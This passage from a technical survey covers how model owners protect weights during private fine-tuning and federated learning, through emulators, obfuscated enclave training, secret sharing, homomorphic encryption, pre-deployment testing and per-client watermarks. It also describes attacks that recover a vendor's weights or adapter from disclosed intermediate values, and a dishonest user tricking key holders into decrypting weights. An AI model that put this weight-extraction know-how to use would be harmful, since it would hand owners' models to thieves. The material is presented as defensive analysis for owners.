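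Without distillation, the customer even holds some of the vendor's original weights. For OPT-6.7B, Xiao and colleagues kept 18 of the 28 middle layers, so the customer had 22 of the 32 layers as the vendor trained them, counting those in the adapter. In Li and colleagues' split-learning experiments, an attacker with 1,000 records replaced five missing layers of an image classifier. Replacing ten layers of a language model would be harder, but the attacker could train on as much public text as its budget allowed.

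Once the vendor offers the adapted model as a service, the customer could send it text, record the answers and train its emulator to reproduce them. The customer already knows the adapter, because it trained it, and lacks only the middle layers. Training the emulator this way would continue the distillation that the vendor began, and the vendor's distillation of GPT2-XL shows how much an emulator can gain from it.

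*VeilTune* (2026) describes a related attack on three other protocols for private fine-tuning, which use split learning, encryption or secret shares. In these protocols, the secret is the vendor's adapter. The customer runs its own inputs through the protocol, records the internal representations or final scores that are revealed, and fits a copy of the adapter to them. Like an attack on an emulator, this works because a customer that knows the structure of a missing part can fit it to values that depend on it.

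Before releasing an emulator, a vendor should therefore let a tester add layers to it and train all of it on public text and on answers from the service. The tester should then compare the result with the full model and with a public model of similar size tuned on the same records. If the public model does as well as the tester's model, the emulator has given the customer little that the customer could not download.

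### ObfuscaTune: the full model in disguise

When the approximate gradients are not good enough, the vendor and the customer can use a third party's machine. In *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024), a cloud company runs the complete model in obfuscated form, with a small part of it in an enclave. The vendor and the customer send their secrets to the enclave. The insider here is the cloud company, which is assumed to be honest but curious.

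Let X hold the activations entering a layer, one row per token, and let W be the layer's weights. The enclave draws a random invertible matrix R and sends XR and R⁻¹W to the unprotected processor, which computes

XR · R⁻¹W = XW

The product is exactly what the ordinary model computes. A second random matrix disguises the output of each attention or feed-forward block until the enclave removes the disguise. The enclave also handles the input and output layers, the normalisation and the loss. For GPT2-XL, this leaves 5.2% of the weights inside the enclave.

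The choice of R matters because computers round numbers. Take the row x = (1, 0.5) and the weights w = (2, −1), whose product is 1.5. With R = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]], the disguised row is (1.5, 1.505) and the disguised weights are (302, −300). Their product is still 453 − 451.5 = 1.5. But if the computer keeps only three digits, 1.505 becomes 1.50 or 1.51, and the product becomes 3 or 0.

The condition number measures this danger. It is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, divided by the least, and for this R it is about 400. Rotations and other orthogonal matrices do not change the length of any vector, so their condition number is 1 and rounding errors do not grow. With the rotation [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], the disguised row is (1, −0.5) and the disguised weights are (0.4, −2.2). An error of 0.005 in the second activation changes the product by only 0.011.

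Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL with LoRA on four question-answering tests:

| Test | No protection | Orthogonal matrices | Arbitrary random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 32.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 34.2% | 33.2% | 14.8% |
| PIQA | 74.1% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| SciQ | 93.5% | 93.6% | 20.5% |

They also compare their 32.6% on WebQuestions with 19.9% for offsite-tuning. About half of this difference is not due to the protection methods, since their model scored 32.4% without protection, while Xiao and colleagues' model scored 26.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

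The forward and backward passes are exact up to rounding, but the updates may not be. The LoRA matrices are outside the enclave and are trained in rotated coordinates. Plain gradient descent would still take an equivalent step, but Adam would not, for the same reason that it does not work with the transforms between pipeline stages. The results suggest that this difference does little harm in fine-tuning.

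ObfuscaTune makes fine-tuning slower, while an emulator makes it faster. Training with ObfuscaTune took 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest GPT-2 and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL, because activations must enter and leave the enclave in every layer. Frikha and colleagues simulated the enclave with a second graphics processor, so the slowdown with a real enclave may differ.

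They tested no attacks. They argue that the cloud company can't work out the weights because it sees only four products involving five unknown matrices, which infinitely many sets of weights and activations would fit. As with perturbed copies, this protects the exact weights better than it protects the model's function. The cloud company still lacks the parts inside the enclave and the matrices that connect one block to the next, but it could try to learn them by training.

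As with ShadowNet, an attack would be easier if a related model were public, because the company could look for the rotation that best aligns the public weights with the disguised ones. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* describes another attack, LoRO, which uses the model's similarity to a public one to undo reordering, scaling and sparse masks. Frikha and colleagues recommend drawing new matrices regularly, for example every hour, but this doesn't remove the relationship to the public model.

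Shortcuts in generating random numbers can also be dangerous. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) breaks related systems whose enclaves save time by making all their noise by combining a fixed set of precomputed vectors. An attacker can work out the space these vectors span and then recover the secret order of the weights. ObfuscaTune needs such a shortcut less, because disguising GPT2-XL from scratch takes less than ten seconds.

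The arrangement also requires that the customer and the cloud company do not collude. The random matrices cancel when the unprotected processor computes the attention layers' queries, keys and values, so the processor holds all three unmasked. A hospital that ran the system in its own server room could submit any text and read the resulting values, so a vendor that distrusts its customer should insist on an independent host.

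## Training on encrypted or secret-shared weights

A better attack may defeat a hidden scaling, a secret rotation or a compressed substitute. Cryptography offers a firmer guarantee, because participants can compute gradients from weights that look to them like random numbers. The guarantee depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, on the parties not pooling what they hold, or on both. Training is much slower, though, and the owner often has to change the network.

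### Arithmetic on shares

In the simplest form of secret sharing, a secret number is the sum of its random-looking shares. Suppose three parties are to hold the weight 7 and keep only the last two digits of every result. The owner draws two shares at random, 63 and 85, and chooses the third to make the total end in 07:

63 + 85 + 59 = 207 → 7

Two parties who pool their shares, 63 and 85, learn nothing about the weight, because for every possible weight there is a third share that would produce it. To multiply the weight by a public 3, each party triples its own share and keeps the last two digits, without exchanging any messages. This gives 89, 55 and 77, which add up to 221, and the last two digits, 21, are the product.

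Multiplying two secrets, such as a hidden weight and a hidden activation, is harder because every share of one must meet every share of the other. The standard solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, is a Beaver triple. This consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, prepared in advance. To multiply x = 7 by y = 4 with a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45, the parties reveal the differences x − a = 2 and y − b = −5, which say nothing about x and y as long as a and b stay secret. Then

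xy = c + 2b − 5a + 2 × (−5) = 45 + 18 − 25 − 10 = 28

and each party can compute its share of this sum alone. But every such multiplication requires messages, and *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) calls the triples the main communication bottleneck. Joint computation of this kind is known as secure multiparty computation, or MPC.

Activation functions are harder to compute on shares. If two parties hold 5 and −3 as shares of 2, applying ReLU to each share gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 2. As *TL++* (2026) explains, the parties must either use an extra protocol to compare hidden numbers exactly or approximate the function.

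### Arithmetic on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers without the key. A toy version shows how. Let the key be s = 123, and let all arithmetic keep only the last four digits. To encrypt 7, the owner multiplies it by 100 to leave room for a small error, picks a random a = 4,321, and computes

b = a × s + 700 + 2 → 2,185

where 2 is the error. The ciphertext is the pair (4,321, 2,185). Subtracting a × s from b gives 702, or 7.02. A participant without the key can triple both numbers to get (2,963, 6,555), which decrypts to 2,106, or 21.06. In real schemes, the key and the ciphertexts are lists of thousands of numbers, and the errors make it infeasible to solve for the key.

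Two ciphertexts can also be multiplied together, but each such multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity. After a fixed number in a row, the ciphertext must be refreshed. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) therefore identifies the number of successive multiplications, called the multiplicative depth, as the main factor in how much computation is needed.

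One ciphertext holds many numbers, and a machine can add or multiply two such lists entry by entry, or rotate a list. Training must express everything in these operations, including the backward pass, which needs Wᵀ as well as W. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, stores each weight matrix by its diagonals. For W₁ = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] from the small network, they are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). With ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the forward pass for the input (1, 2) is

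(1, 0.5) ∘ (1, 2) + (0, 0.5) ∘ (2, 1) = (1, 1.5)

Rotating the second diagonal to (0.5, 0) turns the matrix into its transpose. For δ = (−1, 0.5), the backward pass is then

(1, 0.5) ∘ (−1, 0.5) + (0.5, 0) ∘ (0.5, −1) = (−0.75, 0.25)

Rotations take time, but they do not add to the multiplicative depth.

### One training step in POSEIDON

*POSEIDON* (Sav and colleagues, 2020; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021) combines the two tools by encrypting the weights and secret-sharing the key. Everyone can encrypt with a common public key, but decryption needs every party. In the toy scheme, three parties might hold the key shares 4,210, 8,805 and 7,108, which add up to 123. To decrypt, each party multiplies a by its own share, giving 1,410, 6,405 and 3,668, which add up to a × s. Each party also adds a small error to its result, because the exact result would reveal its share.

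A training step goes as follows:

1. The coordinating party sends the encrypted weights to all the others.
2. Each party multiplies them by its own records. It can leave the records unencrypted because they never leave its machine, but the result is a ciphertext.
3. It applies a polynomial in place of the activation function, since a polynomial consists only of additions and multiplications.
4. It subtracts the targets from the encrypted outputs and runs the backward pass on ciphertexts, using the polynomial's derivative.
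5. The parties add up their encrypted gradients, and the coordinating party updates the encrypted weights.

When a ciphertext runs out of capacity, the parties refresh it together. Each adds a secret random mask, and they jointly decrypt the masked value. They then encrypt it again and subtract the masks under encryption. With masks of 20, −5 and 31, a weight of 7 would decrypt to 53. Real masks are far larger than the values they hide. This takes much less computation than having one machine refresh the ciphertext alone, but every key holder must be online.

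No party sees the weights or another party's gradients, so training doesn't need a separate secure aggregation step. Nobody can monitor the loss unless all the key holders agree to decrypt it.

The model can stay encrypted after training. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) describes how a user downloads the encrypted weights and runs the forward pass on its own record. The key holders then convert the result into a ciphertext that only this user can decrypt. Unlike a client with a perturbed copy, the user needs the key holders for every prediction, so they can count and refuse requests.

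Sav and colleagues used ten parties to train a three-layer network on the 60,000 MNIST images in less than two hours. The network reached about 90% accuracy, about two percentage points lower than with unencrypted training and the original activation function. Computation and communication grew in proportion to the number of parties. For larger networks on the CIFAR photographs, they extrapolated the training times and simulated the effect of encryption on accuracy.

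### Where the gradients become approximate

The small network shows what a polynomial does to the gradients. The quadratic that fits ReLU best between −2 and 2, by least squares, is

p(z) = 0.1875 + 0.5z + 0.2344z²

For the input (1, 2), the hidden activations change from (1, 1.5) to (0.922, 1.465), and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.379.

| | ReLU | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for W₂ | [−0.5, −0.75] | [−0.573, −0.910] |
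| Gradient for W₁ | [[−1, −2], [0.5, 1]] | [[−1.203, −2.407], [0.747, 1.494]] |

The gradients all have the correct sign but are 15% to 49% too large. The polynomial is useless outside the interval. At z = −10, it gives 18.6 instead of 0, so the owner must keep activations within range without being able to see them.

These are the exact gradients of a different network, one that uses the quadratic. If the owner trains that network from scratch and keeps the quadratic for predictions, the only loss is any drop in accuracy from the weaker activation function. The mismatch matters more for an existing model trained with ReLU or with softmax, which turns a transformer's attention scores into proportions. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) replaces softmax with a Gaussian function, and *Felid* (2026) also considers a quadratic one. Both fine-tune an altered transformer.

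Encrypted training may also change the loss or the path the gradients take. Mihara uses squared error, whose gradient at the output is proportional to the error and needs no softmax. *ReBoot* (2025), an earlier system for training on encrypted data, uses local learning signals. In a deep network trained this way, each block of layers has its own loss and, unlike in ordinary backpropagation, passes no gradient to the block below.

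MPC can avoid crude polynomial approximations because the parties can compare hidden numbers, although each comparison requires them to exchange messages. *VeilTune*, which fine-tunes a language model on secret shares, approximates its activation function with a polynomial only between −4 and 4 and uses an almost exact formula elsewhere. The largest error is 0.00027.

Shares are whole numbers, so the parties must store fractions as multiples of a small unit, here 2⁻¹⁶ or about 0.000015. A gradient of 0.000005 would round to zero. *VeilTune* therefore multiplies gradients by 256 during the backward pass and divides them by 256 at the end. During the pass, the gradient in this example becomes about 84 units. The scaling reduced the relative error of the gradient from 15.7% to 0.54%.

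Rounding also causes rare errors of about four billion, because each party drops the surplus digits of its own share after every multiplication. A training step involves millions of these operations. If any entry of the gradient exceeds 10, *VeilTune* cancels the whole update by multiplying it by a hidden zero, so neither party knows which updates were cancelled. The table shows how often updates were cancelled and how accurate the models were, averaged over three runs.

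| Task | Average tokens per input | Steps skipped | Plain training | Training on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17 | about 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 56 | about 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 68 | about 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 100 | about half | 92.0% | 90.3% |

Skipping the corrupted steps is essential. An RTE run that kept them ended at 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. *VeilTune* attributes the remaining gap to the skipped steps, but its control experiment contradicts this. Leaving the same steps out of plain training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on every task, so most of the gap on Yelp and RTE must have another cause or be due to chance.

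### Training from scratch in 2026

Mihara's network has 196 inputs, 32 hidden units and 16 outputs, or 6,784 weights. Training it for ten passes over 4,800 MNIST images took 2,967 seconds on a graphics processor, with the weights, images, labels and gradients all encrypted. It reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted version with the same polynomial activation. Because the activation was the same, the difference of 0.06 percentage points measures only the error that encryption adds. Both results come from a single starting point.

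Without encryption, the same training needs about two billion arithmetic operations, roughly six per weight per example. A laptop can do this in a second or so, so encryption makes the training thousands of times slower. Moving the refreshing from the main processor to the graphics processor had already made Mihara's program much faster, cutting the time for a test of 100 updates from 14,268 seconds to 293.

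A single key owner encrypts everything and decrypts the finished model, so the insider is the machine that does the computing. This would suit an owner who rents hardware they don't trust. It does not suit several organisations with private records unless they split the key among themselves, as in POSEIDON.

### Fine-tuning language models

Encrypted fine-tuning has reached much larger models, mostly by leaving their weights unencrypted. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, worked with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. Remote machines hold the public weights and compute on the customer's encrypted data. The encryption protects the data and the gradients from these machines, but it does not help a vendor hide its model from the customer.

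| System | Model | What is hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sav and colleagues | Three-layer network | Weights and gradients from every party, each party's records from the others |
| Mihara | 6,784 weights | Weights, data and gradients from the computing server |
| *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* | BERT-style transformer | Data and adapter from the server; the data owner has the key |
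| Frery and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Data and gradients from the remote machines |
| *VeilTune* | RoBERTa-large | Adapter from the data owner, data from the vendor |

*VeilTune* comes closest to what a vendor needs, but it hides only the adapter, a set of small LoRA matrices in the last eight of RoBERTa-large's 24 transformer blocks. The data owner runs the lower blocks, whose weights are public, and splits the activations into shares. Both parties then work on shares, and only the vendor receives the trained adapter.

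The public weights reduce communication because the parties can multiply a share by a public number without exchanging messages, as they did with 3 in the first example. In a step built from standard MPC operations, the matrix products accounted for only 9% of the communication. If the vendor's base model were secret too, each of those products would need Beaver triples.

Even so, training on 32 sentences from SST-2 took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party on a fast local network, and 27.7 hours on a slower connection between distant sites. One step took 59.6 seconds on two servers, each with an A100 graphics processor. The same step in plain training needs fewer than 10¹² operations, and an A100 can do more than 10¹³ a second, so the slowdown is roughly 600-fold or more on the fast network and ten times that on the slow one.

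*VeilTune* cites another group's figures of 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes, obtained on different hardware, for tuning all of RoBERTa-large's weights under MPC. These are the closest published figures for the resources needed to train a language model whose weights are all secret. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, far fewer than the models vendors want to protect.

A designer can reduce the overhead by secret-sharing only part of the network. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), clients keep the lower layers unencrypted, while the upper part is secret-shared among three servers. This allows training of complex architectures that would be infeasible to train entirely under MPC. But each client then has its own lower layers, and Li and colleagues' attacks on split learning showed how much such layers can help an attacker steal the model.

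### What an insider can still obtain

A protocol can keep every weight encrypted and still reveal the model through the intermediate results it discloses. *VeilTune* uses such results to copy the vendor's adapter from three earlier fine-tuning protocols. With one of them, the hidden representations of a single batch of 32 examples were enough to fit an adapter that agreed with the vendor's on 99.2% of SST-2 test inputs, compared with 90.6% for a model that the data owner trained alone. The attack doesn't contradict the protocols' security proofs, which all permit these disclosures. Under any of these methods, an attacker can also try to extract the finished model from its answers, an attack that Sav and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

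Parties who pool enough shares of the key or the weights can recover the whole model. Decryption in POSEIDON requires every party, so a vendor that holds one share of the key is safe even if all the clients collude. However, if one party loses its share, nobody can decrypt the model again. *VeilTune* relies on an outside dealer to supply its Beaver triples. If the dealer in the multiplication example told the data owner that a = 5, the data owner could work out the weight, because everyone sees that the difference between the weight and a is 2. Using two servers offers little protection if the same company owns both, even if the protocol assumes they won't collude.

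These systems also assume that participants follow the protocol, and POSEIDON's design suggests how a dishonest user could steal the weights. The user could submit a ciphertext of the weights in place of a prediction and ask the key holders, who cannot see what it contains, to convert it so that the user can decrypt it. In Mihara's scheme, one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, nearly five times the number of weights in his network. Before helping anyone decrypt a result, the key holders should therefore either run the forward pass themselves or blank out everything except the few positions meant for the answer.

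## Testing the gradients and the secrecy before deployment

Even when a protocol has a security proof, the program that runs it can contain mistakes. Most methods that don't use cryptography have no proof that they protect the secret their owner cares about. The owner should therefore test the finished pipeline on public data before anyone else joins. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

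| Step | Comparison | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradient of each layer | Protected and unprotected training, with the same weights and batch | A wrong or missing correction |
| 2. Finite differences | The gradient and the measured change in the real model's loss | A gradient of the wrong function, or the same mistake in both programs |
| 3. Updates and loss curves | Weights after several steps, then losses over a long run | Optimizer memory in the wrong coordinates, or slow drift |
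| 4. Rounding | A frozen model before and after the planned number of transforms | Errors that build up |
| 5. Adaptive attack | An insider and an outsider with the same data and budget | Secrets that participation reveals |
| 6. Marks | Marked copies, altered copies and unrelated models | A leak that nobody can trace, or blame on the wrong party |

### Gradients, layer by layer

The tester starts two programs from the same seed, so that they share their starting weights, the order of the data and random choices such as which units to drop. One program trains normally and the other uses the protection. The protection needs its own source of random numbers. If it draws from the one used for training, the programs soon drop different units, and their gradients differ because of the dropped units rather than the protection itself.

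For each layer, the tester converts the protected gradient back to the owner's coordinates and computes

relative error = ‖G′ − G‖ / ‖G‖

where G is the unprotected gradient, G′ is the converted one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If the programmer forgets the r²β term in the server's formula for the perturbed copy of the small network, the output layer still gets the right gradient, because β is zero there. The hidden layer gets [[−1.16, −2.32], [0.18, 0.36]] instead of [[−1, −2], [0.5, 1]], an error of 32%. Every entry has the right sign, so training would probably make progress, and a loss curve might not reveal the mistake. Measuring the error of each layer separately does reveal it, and also points to the missing term. A single error for the whole model is less useful, because if one layer's gradient is 1% of the length of the full gradient, it could be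 missing entirely and the overall error would be only 1%.

Two correct programs can produce slightly different gradients because of rounding. The tester can measure the size of this effect by running the unprotected program twice and adding up the batch in a different order the second time. Repeating the comparison between programs in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits instead of 7, also helps. Rounding differences then shrink by a factor of several hundred million, while the error from a missing term stays as large as before.

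Emulators, sketches and added noise give inexact gradients by design, so the owner has to choose a tolerance. The tester can average the error over many random draws, which shrinks pure noise towards zero but leaves any bias, such as that of matrix sketching.

The two programs may share a mistake, for example if they use the same code for a layer's backward pass. A finite-difference check avoids the backward pass altogether. The tester raises and lowers a weight w by a small step s, measures the loss L both times, and compares the gradient with

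(L(w + s) − L(w − s)) / 2s

The losses used to check a gradient must come from the owner's real model. In the one-weight example of offsite-tuning, the emulator h + 1 gave a gradient of −1. With a step of 0.01 in each direction, the emulator's own losses are 0.49005 and 0.51005, which also give a slope of −1, so the emulator passes a test against its own losses. The full model's losses are 0.4802 and 0.5202, and their slope of −2 shows that the emulator's gradient is wrong.

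A large model has too many weights to check one by one, so the tester can move them all at once, each by +s or −s at random, and compare the measured slope in that direction with the slope computed from the gradient. Testing a few random directions catches almost any mistake. In double precision, a step of about 10⁻⁵ usually works. Larger steps add error from curvature and switch ReLU units on or off, while very small ones add too much rounding error.

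### What a matching forward pass misses

Right after a transform, a pipeline can return the same outputs and losses as the unprotected model and still take a wrong next step. The momentum from earlier batches is in the old coordinates, so Long and colleagues transform it together with the weights. In this example, a programmer forgets to do so. A layer with weights [1, 2] and momentum [0.3, 0.1] is transformed by the rotation [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]]. The participant now holds the weights [2.2, 0.4] and should hold the momentum [0.26, −0.18]. The table shows a step with a learning rate of 1 and, for simplicity, no new gradient.

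| Momentum | New weights | In the original coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | [1.94, 0.58] | [0.7, 1.9] |
| Left as it was | [1.9, 0.3] | [0.9, 1.7] |

With the old momentum, the first weight moves a third as far as it should and the second moves three times as far. Momentum starts at zero, so testing only the first step would not reveal this error. The tester should take several steps, with at least one transform in between, and compare the weights after each step. Adam also fails this test because its steps do not rotate with the weights.

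A falling loss is weak evidence that the updates are correct. As Long and colleagues point out, a plain gradient step on stretched weights is a valid step for a different network, so training continues along another path. The test run also has to be long. In their GPT-2 experiments, the run with the strongest stretching (ε = 0.5) drifted slowly from the baseline for at least 100 transforms before it became unstable. Someone who stopped after 100 transforms, or about 50 million of the 1.9 billion training tokens, might have accepted the pipeline. To judge whether a small gap from the baseline matters, the tester can train several unprotected models from different seeds and compare their losses.

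### Rounding error from repeated transforms

Each transform multiplies the weights by a matrix, and each multiplication rounds. Training tends to correct such errors, but a finished model has nothing to correct them, so this test needs a frozen model. For n orthogonal transforms, Long and colleagues derive the approximate bound

relative error of the weights ≲ n · d · u · κ_W

where d is the layer's width, u is the relative error from rounding one number, and κ_W is the condition number of the weight matrix. They give an example with a width of 1,000, a condition number of 1,000 and 10,000 transforms. Single precision has a u of about 10⁻⁸, so the bound is

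10⁴ × 10³ × 10⁻⁸ × 10³ = 100

An error of up to 100 times the weights could destroy the model entirely. (With the exact single-precision u of 6 × 10⁻⁸, the bound rises to 600.) Their remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in double precision, apply every transform to it, and round it to single precision only for use. In double precision, u is about 10⁻¹⁶, which lowers the bound to 10⁻⁶.

Transforms that also stretch the weights have a condition number κ above 1, and the bound then grows exponentially:

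relative error ≲ d · u · κ_W · κ(κⁿ − 1)/(κ − 1)

For ε = 0.01, κ can be as large as e^(2ε) = e^0.02, or about 1.02, so after 1,000 transforms κⁿ can reach e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. Even with the double-precision master copy, the bound is then about 2.5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The measured drift is far smaller than the bound. After 10,000 orthogonal transforms in single precision, without a master copy, the perplexity of Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B had changed by less than 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new output probabilities, which is 0 for identical outputs, stayed below 4 × 10⁻⁵. The bound applies to weights rather than outputs, but a model whose weights were off by a factor of 100 could not produce outputs this close to the original.

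Much of the gap exists because the bound is conservative. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so the factor κ_W is unnecessary for them, and without it the bound of 100 becomes 0.1. Long and colleagues' program also converts the weights to double precision for each multiplication and rounds them back only once. That adds an error of about 10⁻⁸ per transform, or 10⁻⁴ in all if every error points the same way. If the errors point in random directions, the total grows with the square root of the number of transforms and reaches about 10⁻⁶.

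The exponential bound is just as cautious, because it assumes that every transform stretches the same direction as the previous ones, whereas random stretches partly cancel. The GPT-2 run with ε = 0.01 stayed close to the baseline through about 3,800 transforms, by which point κⁿ would be about 10³³, although training may have repaired some of the damage.

A low bound is therefore reassuring, but a high one means only that the owner needs to measure. In the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, Long and colleagues' models drifted until they were unusable without a master copy. With one, they remained stable for all 10,000 transforms. But at one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, and a month of service needs 86,400. The test should include at least as many transforms as the owner plans to use. The tester should also check that TᵀT is close to the identity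 matrix, because the usual method of generating random rotations becomes inaccurate at low precision.

### An attacker who has read the design

Testers can check gradients against the correct values, but they have no such reference for secrecy. When an attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may have been poor.

Researchers who study adversarial examples have long dealt with this problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommended adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, may use everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model. Hardly any designers tested their defences this way in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

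In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many designers had reused attacks that beat earlier defences, without considering what their own defence changed. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its source code, guessed where the defence might fail, and revised the guess after each attempt. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' and used only known techniques. They conclude that nobody can automate this work, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

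They studied adversarial examples rather than stolen weights, but here too, a defence's success against attacks that nobody adapted to it is not evidence of safety. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested their perturbed copies only against unadapted attacks and did not try the regression on a client's labelled records. They acknowledge that their method alone does not stop every attack by curious clients.

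Much of Tramèr and colleagues' advice applies to secrecy tests with little change. The attacker should concentrate on the part that the secrecy depends on, such as the few offsets of a perturbed copy or the one unknown rotation at each boundary of a pipeline. The attacker's objective must also match the owner's definition of failure, because an attacker can fail to find the exact weights and still have a working copy.

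Averaging results across attacks can also hide failures. If two attacks each fool the model on half of the test images, together they may fool it on anywhere from half of the images to all of them. The tester should therefore count an image as safe only if every attack failed on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If the owner then changes the defence, the attacker must get the new design and start again.

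The tester should give the attacker:

- the full design and source code, without the secret random numbers;
- as many labelled records as the best-supplied participant has;
- every value a participant receives during the whole run, including old copies of the model;
- the same material from accomplices, up to the largest coalition the owner wants to withstand;
- permission to send false values, unless the pipeline detects and rejects them.

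The tester should first run the attack with the protection switched off. If the attack fails even then, its failure against the protected model is not evidence that the protection works. The tester should then increase the attacker's data, computing power and number of accomplices step by step. If the stolen copy is still improving when the budget runs out, an attacker with more resources would do better, so the result is only a lower bound on what the pipeline leaks.

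### Comparing the insider with an outsider

To measure how much more a participant can copy than someone who can only query the model, the tester gives an outsider the same records, computing power and number of queries as the participant, but nothing from the training run.

Suppose the outsider builds a copy that agrees with the model on 85% of inputs. If the insider's copy agrees on 97%, the protocol leaks, and the owner should look for the values that improved the insider's copy. If the insider's copy agrees on 86%, participating in training helped the insider little, and stricter limits on queries would protect the model more than further changes to the training. With 1,000 test inputs, a gap of one percentage point could be due to chance.

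The owner should also compare how much computing power an insider and an outsider need to make their copies. The insider's copy may be no better than the outsider's but take a hundredth of the computing power, which a table of accuracies would not show.

### Marking each copy

No attack test can rule out a leak, so the owner should also be able to recognise a leaked copy and find out who leaked it. This applies wherever a participant receives a working model or something that could be made into one, such as a perturbed copy, an emulator, or a model in an enclave on the participant's own machine.

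*WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first watermark for federated learning. The server creates 100 trigger images of random noise, adds a pattern to each, and trains the model to give a chosen answer for each pattern. To test a suspected copy, the owner only has to submit the triggers and count the expected answers. The server needs no real training data, and the clients train as usual.

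The difficult part is choosing when to embed the mark. When the server embedded it only once, before training, the clients' updates erased most of it, and the final models gave the expected answer for about 27% of the triggers on MNIST and 15% on CIFAR-10. If the server adds the mark only at the end, a client can leak the nearly identical unmarked model from the round before. WAFFLE therefore renews the mark after every round. With this method, the final models gave the expected answer for about 99% of the triggers, lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and took about 3% more computation to train.

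Tekgul and colleagues consider a model stolen if it gives at least 47 of the 100 expected answers. A model that guessed among ten classes independently for each image would have a probability below 2⁻⁶⁴ of reaching that number. But the images are not independent, because each pattern appears in ten of them. If an unrelated model gave all ten the same answer, it would in effect guess only ten times, and about one such model in 600 would get at least half of the patterns right. An owner should therefore test the triggers on many unrelated models before relying on such a small probability.

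All clients receive the same WAFFLE mark, so it shows where a model came from but not who leaked it. FedIPR lets each client embed its own mark and so claim a share in the model. *FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) objects that nobody can monitor what the clients embed, and that a malicious client could add a harmful backdoor along with its mark.

In FedTracker, the server does all the marking. It embeds a shared mark in the model's behaviour, as WAFFLE does, and then writes a 128-bit fingerprint into the weights of each client's copy. The fingerprint is in the batch normalisation layers, which standardise each unit's activations and multiply them by a learned scale. If g is the list of these scales and K is a secret matrix for that client, the signs of the numbers in Kg encode the fingerprint. The owner compares a leaked copy with every client's fingerprint and picks the closest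 match. In Shao and colleagues' tests with up to 50 clients, this always identified the right client, and the model lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy.

They also found that WAFFLE can ruin models with batch normalisation. Its trigger images look nothing like real data, so they distort the statistics in the batch normalisation layers. The accuracy of one classifier with these layers fell from 89.92% to 21.34% on CIFAR-10. FedTracker does not change these layers while it embeds the shared mark.

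The owner needs the leaked weights to read a fingerprint, and won't have them if the thief only offers the model as an online service. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case, TraMark, which puts a different mark into the behaviour of each copy. TraMark first trains the model normally for half of the rounds. The server then reserves the 1% of weights with the smallest values for marks. It stops averaging these weights across clients and instead trains each client's set on that client's own triggers in every round.

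| Method | What the owner can identify | How the owner reads the mark | Success in the designers' tests | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAFFLE | The federation | Queries | About 99% of triggers | Up to 0.7 points |
| FedTracker | The client | Weights | 100% of copies | Within 1 point |
| TraMark | The client | Queries | 99.58% of copies | 0.54 points |

TraMark's 99.58% corresponds to one failure in 240 copies, from three runs with ten clients in each of eight settings. Xu and colleagues also tested FedTracker, which identified only 87.5% of the copies on average, and 50% to 60% on CIFAR-10. It reduced accuracy by an average of 4.19 percentage points, about three of which came from a single setting where accuracy collapsed. Shao and colleagues had added batch normalisation to several of their networks, so a difference in architecture may explain part of the disagreement between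 the two groups' results. Because the rate may vary with architecture, an owner should measure it on the actual model.

TraMark doesn't mark the copies it sends out in the first half of training, and a client can leak one of those. The server also needs each client's separate update for the marked weights, so secure aggregation can cover only the other 99% of the weights. Because the copies differ, clients compute their gradients at slightly different weights, and the owner should repeat the gradient tests with the marks in place.

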